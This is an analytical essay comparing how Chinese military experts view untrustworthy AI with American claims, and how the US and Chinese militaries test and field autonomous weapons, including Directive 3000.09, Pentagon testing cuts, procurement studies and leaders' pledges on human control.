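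## Do Chinese military experts accept untrustworthy AI?

Many Chinese military experts say in print that they don't accept untrustworthy AI. In journal articles from 2020 to 2022, officers, weapons engineers and academics worried about AI systems that nobody could fully explain or control. Some also complained that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, lacked proper standards for testing them. American officials have often implied that China is less scrupulous, usually without giving much evidence. But the PLA could field systems these experts distrust.

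### What American officials have said

People tend to confuse three accusations: that China has fewer ethical limits on military AI, that it shows no evidence of safeguards, and that it knowingly fields unreliable systems. One could be true without the others. An army with few ethical limits might still test its weapons thoroughly, and a careful army might keep its tests secret.

In July 2020, Nand Mulchandani, acting director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told reporters that China and Russia were developing and exporting autonomous combat systems "without providing any evidence of adequate technical or ethical safeguards", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon AI Gains ‘Overwhelming Support’ From Tech Firms* (2020). He was right about the lack of evidence on testing, at least. Kania's Brookings Institution paper *“AI Weapons” in Chinese Military Innovation*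 (2020) had noted that April that the PLA hadn't published any policy on how it tests such weapons.

But The National Interest's *Can Chinese and Russian Drones Attack Without Human Approval?*, which quotes Mulchandani, opens with the much bigger claim that China and Russia "are not paying attention to ethical limits". A lack of evidence for safeguards doesn't prove that there are none, since the United States also keeps some of its AI tests secret.

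Lloyd Austin, the defence secretary, drew a gentler contrast in July 2021, saying that the United States would compete with China but "do it the right way", according to Breaking Defense's *SecDef Austin Commits US To ‘Responsible AI’* (2021). Federal News Network quotes him as promising not to "cut corners on safety, security or ethics". His main evidence about China was that Beijing "already talks about" using AI for surveillance, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons, as The National Interest's *Pentagon Announces New "Responsible AI" Strategy* reports, but the United States was also exploring autonomous weapons.

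In July 2023 Lt. Gen. Richard Moore, who was in charge of the US Air Force's plans and programmes, said that Americans had "a moral compass. Not everybody does." He named no country. Stars and Stripes (2023) reports that he later clarified by email that the Air Force would not act on information from AI unless it could ensure that the information accorded with American values, and that he didn't expect any potential adversary to take the same position. He gave no examples to support this prediction.

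GovCIO Media's *U.S. Faces New Era of AI-Driven Conflict with China* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, described Beijing as free of "ethical guardrails" at a defence forum in California in late 2025. That description is the reporter's paraphrase. Michael's quoted words, "The adversary has no rules on this. None," were about cyber operations that use AI agents. At the same event, Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Indo-Pacific, called for taking "a little bit more legal risk to reduce our physical risk", which makes criticising China for having no rules a little awkward. Paparo also said that humans should keep control of offensive operations.

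An earlier defence secretary, Mark Esper, was more specific in November 2019, when he warned that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones to the Middle East "advertised as capable of full autonomy". Kania thinks he may have meant a drone from a company called Ziyan. The advertising is some evidence of what Chinese companies are willing to sell. But arms manufacturers have a reason to exaggerate, and Kania points out that nobody can judge a drone's autonomy from its appearance.

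The best evidence that China has fewer ethical limits is probably how its government uses AI at home. Kania argues that using AI for social control, including in Xinjiang, contradicts China's stated commitment to ethical AI. But this is weak evidence of whether Chinese weapons work properly, since a surveillance system can be both oppressive and reliable.

In the remarks reported, none of these officials accused China of knowingly fielding unreliable weapons. Kania came closest when she warned that the PLA "could rush to deploy" unsafe or untested systems, but she also found no clear evidence that the PLA was more eager than other militaries to take humans out of decisions.

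### How Bresnick chose and read the articles

In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study for the Georgetown research centre CSET, Bresnick (2024) examined what Chinese experts tell each other about these problems. He searched a large database of Chinese journals for titles and abstracts from 2020 to 2022 that mentioned AI or machine learning alongside terms such as "weapon", "deterrence" or "strategic stability". He read the 130 relevant articles in full and logged in detail the concerns and recommendations in the 59 that discussed obstacles to developing or using military AI.

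PLA officers and researchers, including staff at military universities, wrote 20 of the 59 articles. Engineers and researchers in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics at civilian universities wrote 12. Most of the other 11 gave no affiliation. More than three quarters of the 59 appeared in journals run by the PLA, the defence industry or other parts of the government. Bresnick argues that the authors were writing mainly for other Chinese specialists and so were unlikely to misrepresent the technology on purpose.

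The study can't show what share of Chinese experts distrust AI, because 71 of the articles didn't discuss obstacles and some of the 59 that did were about sensors or communications. Its search terms may also have turned up a larger share of worried authors than a broader search would have, because people who write about AI and strategic stability (roughly, neither side having a reason to strike first) are often writing about how AI might upset it.

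Bresnick also counted some recommendations as evidence of problems. If an author wrote that China should develop better sensors, Bresnick inferred that the current ones were inadequate. This approach is sensible, because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, but some of these recommendations may have been routine suggestions for further research.

### What the authors distrust

The table summarises the qualities that the authors found lacking in current AI.

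| Quality | What it means | What worried the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | People can find out why a system gave an answer | Commanders may not trust its advice; especially risky in nuclear command or early warning |
| Controllability | People can direct the system and stop it | Humans may lose control, which could escalate a conflict |
| Reliability | The system works correctly time after time | Failures could make war between great powers more likely |
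| Robustness | It keeps working in new conditions or under attack | An enemy can fool it with inputs designed to cause mistakes |
| Predictability | People can tell in advance what it will do | Accidents and mistakes |
| Bias | Its errors lean in a particular direction | Misjudgements and false alarms, particularly in image recognition |

The most common complaint was a lack of explainability. In Bresnick's list of 20 concerns about trustworthiness, eight are about explainability and one is about bias. Some authors added that AI can't make value judgements or tell soldiers from civilians. Others wrote that autonomous weapons would remain fragile and unstable even as they became more complicated.

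The list's sources make it a little less impressive. The 20 concerns come from 18 articles, and a single article by Zeng Zilin, about how the American military is adopting AI, supports five of them. Both entries on controllability rely on articles about law and crime, one of which appeared in the *Journal of Karamay*, which is not a leading military publication. But authors affiliated with the PLA also raised the danger of losing control, in the journal *Foreign Affairs Review*.

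Some Chinese authors may therefore be repeating American concerns. A reviewer of Bresnick's study suspected this of an article warning that cyberattacks could lead to war, because Chinese analysts rarely discuss that possibility and Americans often do. Such authors may still be sincere, since an engineer can read about a weakness in American systems and recognise it in Chinese ones.

Other concerns are clearly about China. It hasn't fought a war in more than four decades, so it has little combat data for training intelligent weapons. Its exercises are less intense than real fighting, and a system trained on them might behave differently in battle. Experts from the Dalian Naval Academy complained that people still write some military data on paper and seldom digitise it.

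Although the authors distrust current AI, most appear to want the PLA to build military AI systems, because they see AI as its best chance of defeating a stronger opponent. Many called AI a "double-edged sword". Bresnick mentions an article in *Military Digest* that explicitly called for caution in applying AI, but far more of the authors' recommendations are about making it work.

### Weak standards and weak tests

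Several authors complained that the PLA's standards for intelligent weapons are inadequate and still at an early stage. They wrote that developers are building underwater and surface drones without robust standards, and one article described combat systems developing in "scattered and chaotic conditions". Without common standards, a drone from one manufacturer may not be able to share data with a missile from another. This is also a safety problem, because it is hard to tell whether a weapon has passed a test when there is no agreed standard.

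Militaries use test and evaluation to check that a system works and is safe enough, both before and after it enters service. The authors generally agreed that intelligent weapons can't be trusted without it, and they openly worried about how China does it. Nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet in a war. The tests are expensive, and some may be dangerous. Researchers don't have a good way to measure how intelligent a system is, which makes it harder to know how much to rely on it.

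If the PLA plans to use drones in a swarm, it needs to test the swarm as well as each drone. Several authors wanted manufacturers, network suppliers and users to test each component thoroughly before connecting it to the others, and then to test the whole system. Others proposed standard datasets for evaluating missiles, better simulations, and dedicated facilities for testing unmanned equipment.

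People who didn't mind unreliable weapons would probably not make such detailed proposals. But the articles are more about how China should improve its testing than about how it tests now, and they don't show whether the PLA would refuse a weapon that failed testing.

American experts have similar complaints. Bresnick cites a February 2022 US Naval Institute article titled "Artificial Intelligence: Too Fragile to Fight?" Few people would take that article as proof that the Pentagon tests its AI well or badly. Bresnick thinks the two militaries face many of the same difficulties, though his study doesn't compare them systematically.

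### Friendly fire and accidental war

The authors worried that untrustworthy AI could attack civilians or the PLA's own forces, or start or worsen a war. For example, a biased or confused system might report an attack that isn't happening, and officers who can't see how it reached that conclusion would have very little time to decide whether to believe it. Some feared that autonomous or cyber weapons could be used against nuclear weapons or the systems that control them.

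A second study, *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* (Bresnick 2024), looked at this danger in more than 50 Chinese articles. Most of the authors worked for the PLA or the defence industry, and almost every article that discussed escalation argued that AI would make it harder to control. Scholars from the PLA Air Force wrote that AI systems would "aggravate the uncontrollable degree" of crises.

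This is surprising because official Chinese military theory is fairly confident about controlling escalation. PLA guidance from 2013 says measured escalation can help achieve political aims. So these authors were able to publish views that fit poorly with official doctrine. But Bresnick sees no sign that Beijing will soon change its approach to crises, and he writes that the PLA continues to make risky manoeuvres near American forces.

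Some authors warned that an arms race could lead countries to deploy AI systems before testing them properly. Kania raised almost the same concern about China. But an author who gives this warning in a Chinese journal may well be thinking of the United States.

### Which American claims does this answer?

Bresnick presents the experts' misgivings as "contrary to some U.S. discussions" of China's views. The only example in his notes is a page from the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. He doesn't quote the page, so readers can't tell from his study exactly which claim he is disputing.

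His other notes about American alarm mostly cite press articles from 2021 and 2023 in which officials and executives warned that the United States was losing to China in AI or falling behind it. Those warnings are about speed rather than caution. The study also provides evidence against them, since most of the Chinese authors believed that the United States was ahead. One article, from a laboratory at Tsinghua University, said that China's military AI was "still in its infancy".

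The study is good evidence that Chinese experts care whether AI works. It doesn't answer Mulchandani's complaint, because articles about the need for safeguards don't show that any are in place. It also does little to rebut the charge that China has fewer ethical limits. Some of the articles discuss ethics and law, but most of the worries are practical, and Kania found that legal and ethical concerns were less prominent in Chinese military writing than in American debates.

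Mark Metcalf, a retired US naval officer who lectures at the University of Virginia, told the reporters who covered Moore's remark that the PLA does think about ethical dilemmas. He said its ethics come from Marxism and the Communist Party, whereas American military ethics draw on Christian thinkers such as Augustine. He said comparing the two was "like apples and oranges". If he is right, it is hard to say that only one side has an ethical position on AI.

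### Earlier and later studies

An earlier CSET study, Ryan Fedasiuk's *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities* (2020), reviewed 58 articles from 2016 to 2020 by similar groups of authors. These authors also feared that an enemy could deceive AI systems or attack them through cyberspace, and that AI could lead to miscalculation. The two studies aren't fully independent, since they come from one research centre and use the same kind of source, but they suggest that these concerns lasted for several years.

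Fedasiuk's study also gives a reason to be careful about treating fear as restraint, since an expert can believe that AI makes war more likely and still want China to have more of it. Many of the experts it covered feared *American* AI, such as an anti-ship missile that might get through Chinese defences. They tended to overestimate what the US military could do, and often cited the gap between the two countries to argue that China should speed up its own research.

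Kania wrote in 2020 that the PLA's eagerness to catch up might lead it to neglect safety and testing, and that only a limited number of Chinese experts had begun to pay attention to the risks of autonomous weapons. But she also described the PLA as "relatively pragmatic" about whether new technology was safe and reliable, and noted that it had long experience of testing conventional weapons.

A month after Moore's remark about a moral compass, Josh Baughman, an analyst at the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, published a paper on what PLA media wrote about generative AI. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How China's PLA Could Use Tech Like ChatGPT* reports that he concluded the PLA wants to be first to use generative AI widely in battle but will not do so "until they can fully trust the technology". PLA writers repeatedly said that a human should stay involved.

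Baughman made an exception for propaganda. He thought China could already use generative AI to produce huge amounts of fake news. Reliability matters less here, because fake news doesn't have to be accurate and a bad story has few consequences. The PLA may therefore be much less cautious about AI that writes social media posts than about AI that chooses targets.

All of these studies predate DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025. Chinese officers may have become more confident in AI since then, or found new reasons to distrust it.

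### Does the PLA act on these concerns?

An article that shows what its author thinks doesn't necessarily show what the PLA does. Authors outside the PLA may not know much about its most secret systems, and those who do can't write freely about them. Bresnick doesn't claim that any of the authors has influence, and the people involved in buying weapons may never read an academic's article about testing, however sensible it is.

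Censorship could distort the record in either direction. Editors may remove the harshest criticism of the PLA, which would make Chinese experts look more satisfied than they are. An author might also write about the American military's problems as a safer way to discuss China's. But the government has some reason to let experts express concern about AI, since this makes China look responsible. Fedasiuk chose journal articles partly because critics could dismiss official statements as "cheap talk". That objection is weaker for articles written for Chinese specialists, but it still applies to some degree.

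Even an honest article can support opposite conclusions about China's caution. Suppose an engineer writes that the PLA has no proper standard for testing drone swarms. This shows that at least one engineer cares about testing. But if the engineer is right, the PLA may be developing swarms that it can't test properly, which is close to what American critics fear.

The journal articles show that people in China have noticed the problem, so if China fields unreliable AI, it won't be because nobody there knew. Evidence that the PLA gave something up after a warning like this, for example by delaying a weapon or rejecting one that failed, would settle the matter, but the articles don't contain any.

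### Why would an army test its weapons if it didn't care about ethics?

Armies have a practical reason to be careful with AI, besides the decency suggested by Moore's talk of a moral compass. Even a ruthless army wants its weapons to hit the enemy. If an AI system looked at 2,000 of an army's own vehicles during a day of fighting and mistook 1 per cent of them for the enemy's, it would mark 20 friendly vehicles as targets, and a general wouldn't need ethical principles to object.

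The Chinese experts make this practical argument themselves. They point out that soldiers who don't trust a system will use it badly or not at all, so the money spent on it is wasted. An enemy who learns how to fool the system can make it useless or even take control of it. The Communist Party has another reason to be careful. Stars and Stripes quotes Metcalf as saying that if an algorithm controls a weapon, then in the worst case "the party loses control". Kania thinks that Chinese leaders who are reluctant to give individual officers much independence may be even more reluctant to give it to machines.

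Self-interest protects everyone else less reliably. An army has a strong reason to check that a missile hits the building it is aimed at, but a much weaker one to check whether the building is full of civilians. Self-interest may also tempt commanders, Chinese or American, to put speed before safety. Kania thinks that military need could outweigh safety if keeping a human involved made Chinese weapons too slow to survive.

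The PLA might also field unreliable AI because it believes the system works, without ever deciding to accept the risk. Combat exposes faults quickly, but the PLA has not fought a war in decades, so a serious fault could stay hidden for years. The officials and companies responsible might have little reason to look for it, especially if their careers or contracts depend on delivering the system. Kania worries that the PLA's lack of combat experience will give it unrealistic expectations of new technology, which realistic training and simulations can only partly correct.

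## How do the two armed forces test and field AI?

The United States has published detailed rules for testing autonomous weapons, and China appears to have published nothing comparable. These rules are weaker evidence of American caution than they used to be, because since 2025 the Pentagon has roughly halved its independent test office and told its staff to adopt AI faster. Chinese experts have complained about their own military's testing, but neither military publishes enough results to show which one fields less reliable systems.

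### How testers check an AI weapon

If an army wants a drone that can find and attack tanks by itself, it should begin testing and evaluation before building the drone and continue for as long as soldiers use it.

| Stage | What happens | For the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Officials decide what the system must do, where, and how often it may fail | It must recognise tanks at dusk and in rain, and leave buses alone |
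| Software checks | Engineers test the code and the model on new data, often in simulation | They show it thousands of unfamiliar pictures, including tractors |
| Developmental testing | Engineers try the whole system on a range and fix its faults | They fly it at parked tanks and jam its signals |
| Operational testing | Ordinary troops use it in realistic conditions | They fly it while other soldiers set out decoys and camouflage |
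| Fielding decision | Senior officials decide whether the results are good enough | They approve it, limit its use or send it back |
| Monitoring | The military collects data and tests again after changes | It repeats some tests after an update or a move from desert to forest |

Developmental testers usually work closely with the manufacturer. Operational testing should be more independent, partly because an engineer who knows how a drone behaves will get better results from it than a tired 20-year-old operator who doesn't.

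### Why is a learning system harder to test?

If a conventional missile's motor works at minus 30 degrees and at plus 50, engineers can be fairly sure that it works at 20. They can't reason this way about software that has learned to recognise tanks from pictures, because it might find a tank in snow and in sand but miss one with branches on its turret. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a study from CNAS, the think tank where Drexel and Kelley worked, mentions two causes: the poor explainability that also worried the Chinese experts, and heavy dependence on training data.

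Rare mistakes are particularly hard to rule out. If the drone has a chance *p* of attacking the wrong thing each time someone uses it, its chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a mistake is:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

A drone that makes this mistake once in 1,000 uses would therefore have about a 37 per cent chance of completing 1,000 trials without making it. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate was lower than one in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 trials without a mistake. Few armies could afford that many on a real range, so they use simulations, but the people who wrote the simulation may not have thought of the branches. If the model is retrained, the earlier trials were also, strictly speaking, tests of a different drone.

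In March 2025, CNAS recommended that the Pentagon give testers and contractors common, validated simulation tools so that they would stop building their own for each project. It also warned of "hidden AI", which suppliers put in products without the testers knowing, and wanted engineers to turn principles such as "equitability" into something testers can measure. These recommendations suggest that American testing had substantial gaps even before the Pentagon's latest push for speed.

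Faster testing isn't always less careful. CNAS points out that a failed test of an uncrewed aircraft poses a different kind of risk to human life, so testers may not need every safety rule written for aircraft with pilots.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a version from 2012. It does not ban autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has chosen.

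Both kinds must go through developmental and operational testing, including tests against an enemy who adapts. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour and show that engineers can quickly reprogram the AI. They must test the software again after later changes to make sure the changes haven't weakened a critical safety feature.

Most new autonomous weapons also need two senior reviews. Before formal development, the Pentagon's policy chief, its research chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon. Before fielding, the policy chief and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the acquisition chief instead of the research chief. The reviewers must confirm, for instance, that the weapon will stop or prompt its operator for instructions if it can't finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended. The weapon also needs a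 legal review.

This procedure is demanding, but it has large exceptions. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior reviews, and neither do supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships by shooting at incoming missiles and other objects. The directive also doesn't apply to autonomous cyber tools, even though cyberattacks are the US government's biggest worry about civilian models. Other Pentagon policies may cover those tools.

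The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't necessarily mean that a person approves every shot. The drone in the example could choose which tanks to attack if a commander had decided where and when to send it.

The directive is also unusually frank about acceptable risk. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not eliminating the risk by never attacking anything. Every army that uses weapons has to accept some risk of this kind. But the directive gives no number, so the officials who review each weapon have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

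### Who can waive a step?

The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior reviews in cases of "urgent military need", according to the Congressional Research Service. The waiver applies to the approvals but not to the testing requirement, which is in a separate section. So a weapon with a waiver should still be tested, but three senior officials would no longer have to agree that the results were good enough.

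It is unclear how much the reviews have affected American weapons. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through one. Breaking Defense (2023) suggested that either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for a review, or any that did had received a waiver. If none had met the conditions, the military might have been avoiding risky designs, or might not have been able to build them yet. If some had received waivers, the military would have been bypassing its own safeguard.

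### The Pentagon's push for speed

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that somebody outside the Army, Navy and Air Force would judge their new weapons. Under Directive 3000.09, the office sets standards for realistic tests of autonomous weapons, approves the test plans of major programmes and decides what data to collect once troops have the weapons. In May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the office cut to 46 people, about half its previous staff, and said that it had been doing redundant work.

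The cut didn't end operational testing, because the services still have their own testers. But a service that has spent years on a weapon wants it to pass. With half as many people, the independent office must either review fewer programmes or review each less closely.

In his January 2026 AI strategy, Hegseth told his department to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that doesn't fully do what its users intend. This is about as explicit a statement of risk tolerance as either government has made.

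In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, Trump told the military and intelligence agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and make the most advanced models available to their staff "without delay". He also wrote that competitors were using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", though the public text gives no evidence.

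The same memorandum requires AI systems to be reliable, robust and controllable, and requires agencies to test them. Officials had 120 days, until about 3 October, to draw up standard methods for testing national security AI. They were also to plan a test range. If they did this work well, American testing could improve even as deployment sped up. But Trump wants the methods published only "where appropriate", so outsiders may not be able to judge them.

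Trump also gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to ask Hegseth how a revised directive would prevent friendly fire. He worried that a hurried update could shorten testing. He added that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into harming civilians in an allied country, so that the ally would expel American forces.

The update was due by about 3 September, but no new text seems to be public as of early December. The update could keep the present tests. Until it appears, the 2023 version is the best guide to American rules.

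Smaller decisions from the same period give mixed evidence about caution. Since 8 September, Pentagon software teams have had to treat AI-written code as unverified and put it through the same or similar checks as code written by people. A person must approve any AI-written change to a function critical for safety or security, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. This is a sensible precaution that adds time to development.

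For defences against drones, however, officials must now count delay as an operational risk. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a copy of a Pentagon press release, describes legal reviews that generally take no more than ten days. The services also won't repeat a weapons safety review for the same system and use unless something important has changed, which is reasonable. But an official who refuses a request must give written reasons, and this may encourage officials with doubts to approve it.

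### Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons

In February 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over how the military could use the company's Claude models. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that the best current models weren't reliable enough for such weapons. Officials said they didn't plan to use Claude for either purpose, but would not let a supplier set the limits.

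The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company challenged the decision in court. In October, Anthropic was asking the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear the case, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*. Companies usually ask for this after a smaller panel of judges has ruled against them.

The two sides also used imprecise terms. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that their dispute had come to involve the definitions in Directive 3000.09. But the directive doesn't define a "fully autonomous" weapon, and it allows weapons that choose their own targets.

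In June Trump turned the Pentagon's position into general policy. Under his memorandum, no company may have the ability to disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or to prevent its use. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) interprets the policy as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

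The government has a fair point, since a system that its supplier can switch off in the middle of a battle isn't reliable either. But developers often know their models' weaknesses better than the customer does, and the policy makes it expensive for them to act on that knowledge. In this dispute, a supplier asked for more caution than its government wanted and lost business over it. That doesn't show that the Pentagon would put Claude in a weapon without testing it.

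### A new command that would test in combat

On 30 September Hegseth announced a plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to spread drones and robots throughout the American military. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that the Pentagon will test these systems in realistic exercises and, "when possible", in combat to decide which to expand.

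Owen West and Max Strasiser, who lead the preparations, repeated the idea in a 19 October letter. "Competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale, and which are cut," they wrote, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. They also promised not to declare anything ready "on paper".

No test range can fully imitate a war, and Hegseth is right that drones in Ukraine have had to change constantly. Collecting data in combat is normal monitoring if the weapon has already passed its tests. If combat replaces some of those tests, nearby soldiers and civilians are exposed to faults that haven't been found yet. Hegseth, West and Strasiser haven't made clear whether they want to collect combat data after testing or in place of some of it, and Directive 3000.09 would allow it only after testing.

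The US military organisation that gets drones to the troops may also judge whether they work. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* expects one joint task force to handle operational testing, training and deployment, and a Senate bill would give a similar command its own authority over operational tests. The Pentagon has also just shrunk the office that was supposed to check such judgements independently.

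The Autonomous Warfare Command doesn't exist yet. In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) reports that West and Strasiser signed a memo on 30 November setting a deadline of 1 October 2027 for it to begin limited operations. The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. Under the memo, Hegseth can still delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't pass the necessary laws.

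### What the PLA reveals about its testing

China's military has a formal testing process too. Regulations that Xi Jinping signed in 2022 set out a sequence similar to the American one, from performance tests through operational tests to checks on equipment in service. China also has a large set of national military standards, known as GJB, but many of them are restricted, so outsiders don't know what an autonomous weapon has to do to pass these tests.

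The PLA has held public competitions for unmanned vehicles since 2014, when it started a series called "Crossing Obstacles" for ground robots. West and Strasiser want to use competitions as well, because they reveal faults that wouldn't appear in a company's own demonstration. But a race over rough ground doesn't test whether a robot can distinguish soldiers from civilians.

Outsiders can see more of the American military than of the PLA, but both keep their most sensitive test results secret. The Pentagon's test office sends Congress an annual report, much of it public, that identifies weapons with serious faults. No comparable Chinese report is known. The Pentagon doesn't publish a list of its waivers, and nobody outside the PLA knows whether it has a similar waiver. Accidents with military AI may stay secret in either country, so a lack of reported Chinese accidents is not evidence that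 the PLA's systems are safe.

### What the PLA asks companies to build

Procurement documents give the best recent view of the PLA's plans. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024 to attract bids from Chinese companies. They used software to find and translate the documents, then read a large subset themselves and checked the Chinese text. They cover command, surveillance, cyber operations and targeting, but leave most robots and autonomous vehicles for later work.

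The PLA requested AI for a wide range of tasks, including tracking ships, recognising submarines from sonar and predicting unrest from news reports. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for tools to make or detect deepfakes.

Many projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months. The researchers found no requests for major weapons, and they think many of these projects were prototypes or trials. Three to six months would be very little time to build and properly test a weapon that chooses targets, but an army that pays for a cheap prototype, finds that it doesn't work and abandons it has been fairly careful. The researchers themselves recommend that the United States support rapid experimentation along with "responsible AI adoption".

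A few requests included performance requirements. One PLA buyer wanted cameras with an "erroneous capture rate" below one in ten million. Others wanted up to 97 per cent accuracy in identifying people from the side of the face. A buyer of deepfake detectors asked for three benchmark datasets along with the software, which suggests some interest in measuring whether the detectors work. These requests are signs that at least some PLA buyers care about reliability, but they don't show how the products performed in tests or how the PLA tests a system that recommends targets.

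The PLA sees decision-support systems partly as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officers, according to Probasco and colleagues. This could be dangerous, because officers with little experience of war are probably less able to notice when the software gives them bad advice and may be less likely to overrule it.

The sample has other limits. It contains no classified requests, so the PLA's most advanced weapons are probably missing. The researchers' examples are hard to check because the documents are no longer online and, given their sensitivity, aren't cited individually. The researchers also can't tell which requests led to a working product.

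CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* identifies 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from the same two years, to 1,560 organisations. State-owned companies and research institutions with long ties to the PLA were still the leading recipients. These suppliers should know how the PLA tests equipment, although some of the requests seem to have been meant for companies without that experience. Dividing the awards by the 9,000 requests would not give a success rate, because the PLA may not publish every award and a contract doesn't prove that the product worked.

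The Pentagon assessments that Probasco and colleagues cite are mostly about how China wants to fight. The Pentagon believes the PLA aims to use AI to find weak points in an opponent's forces and strike them precisely. This explains why the PLA wants so many sensors and so much data, but it doesn't show how well the PLA tests its systems.

### Promises to keep humans involved

The clearest limit the two countries share concerns nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi agreed in Peru in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use them, and both governments reported the agreement. The public statement was useful but narrow, because a president could still order a nuclear strike based on a faulty AI system's false report of incoming missiles.

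China has called for stronger limits on military AI, but with a conveniently narrow definition of what to ban. At a United Nations meeting in 2018, it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, which it defined as weapons that, among other features, nobody can stop once they have started. Few generals would want such a weapon, and a drone that chose its own targets but could be switched off would probably fall outside the ban.

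In March 2026, after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, a Chinese defence ministry spokesman criticised the American military's use of AI. He warned that giving algorithms power over life and death could lead to a future like the one in *The Terminator*. The warning is reasonable, but it is easy to make about a rival, and he announced no new limits on the PLA's use of AI.

Neither country has consistently supported the international summits on responsible military AI. Both backed a general call to action at the first, in The Hague in 2023. The United States endorsed a more detailed plan in Seoul in 2024, while China did not. In February 2026, 35 countries endorsed a declaration in Spain, but neither the United States nor China did. None of these documents was binding, so refusing to sign isn't proof of recklessness, though signing would have had little downside for either country.

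The latest promise comes from Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports the account of Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, who was presenting the agreement as a major achievement of the trip. No joint text is known to contain the agreement, and Bessent described it in two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human.

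The second version would allow much more. If a general ordered 500 drones into a battle and each then picked its own targets, a human would have been involved in launching the operation. Directive 3000.09 could permit such an attack, and China's 2018 position probably could too. Bessent also didn't describe how either side could check that the other was keeping its word.

### Testing practices from an unofficial dialogue

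American, Chinese, Indian and European experts have reached a more specific agreement on testing military AI than their governments have. After nearly two years of talks, they completed a paper recommending 22 practices, which CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarises. These were "track 2" talks, meaning the participants did not negotiate for their governments. Earlier meetings included former officials as well as academics.

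The experts want systems tested throughout their lives, in conditions as close as possible to real use. They want testers to examine the whole weapon as well as its parts, and to attack its data and models as an enemy would. Someone should also look for new hazards before the military moves a system to a new kind of operation. For command systems, the experts want plans to prevent and recover from catastrophic errors. They also suggest standards for investigating serious incidents, including those in exercises.

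Much of this is already in Directive 3000.09, so the Chinese participants' agreement is some evidence that experts in both countries have similar ideas about good testing, though it is little evidence that the PLA follows them. The experts also recommend that governments treat military AI with "caution, pause, and review" until they have more experience with it. Trump's instruction to deploy the most advanced models without delay is hard to reconcile with that advice.

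They also recommend that governments publish parts of how they test military AI, which would make the two militaries easier to compare. The United States did this in 2023 and could do it again by releasing the updated directive. China could begin by publishing its rules for testing autonomous weapons, if it has any.

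## How does the belief that China is less cautious shape US policy?

American officials often cite China when they oppose AI regulation or restrict exports, but they usually describe the country as a rival and seldom call it careless. The clearest exception came in November 2026, when the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called Chinese models "dangerous" and said that an American lead was the best defence against them.

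### Two arguments that sound alike

People who say "China will not slow down, so we cannot" assume that China will keep improving its AI whatever the United States does, and that falling behind would hurt the United States. Their argument is about rivalry and doesn't depend on how careful Chinese developers are. An official who feared Chinese military power would want to stay ahead even if every Chinese company tested its models as thoroughly as Anthropic does.

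The argument that the United States must stay ahead because Chinese AI is unsafe assumes that Chinese AI is more likely than American AI to cause accidents or help criminals, and that an American lead would reduce that danger. The second assumption gets less attention than it should. An American lead doesn't stop a Chinese laboratory from losing control of a model or a hacker from downloading one.

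If Chinese models did well in every safety test next year, the argument about Chinese accidents would be much weaker, but the argument about rivalry would be unaffected. The two arguments also lead to different policies. Someone who mainly fears Chinese accidents has a reason to help Chinese developers test their models, while someone who only wants the United States to win may not.

### A model of the race

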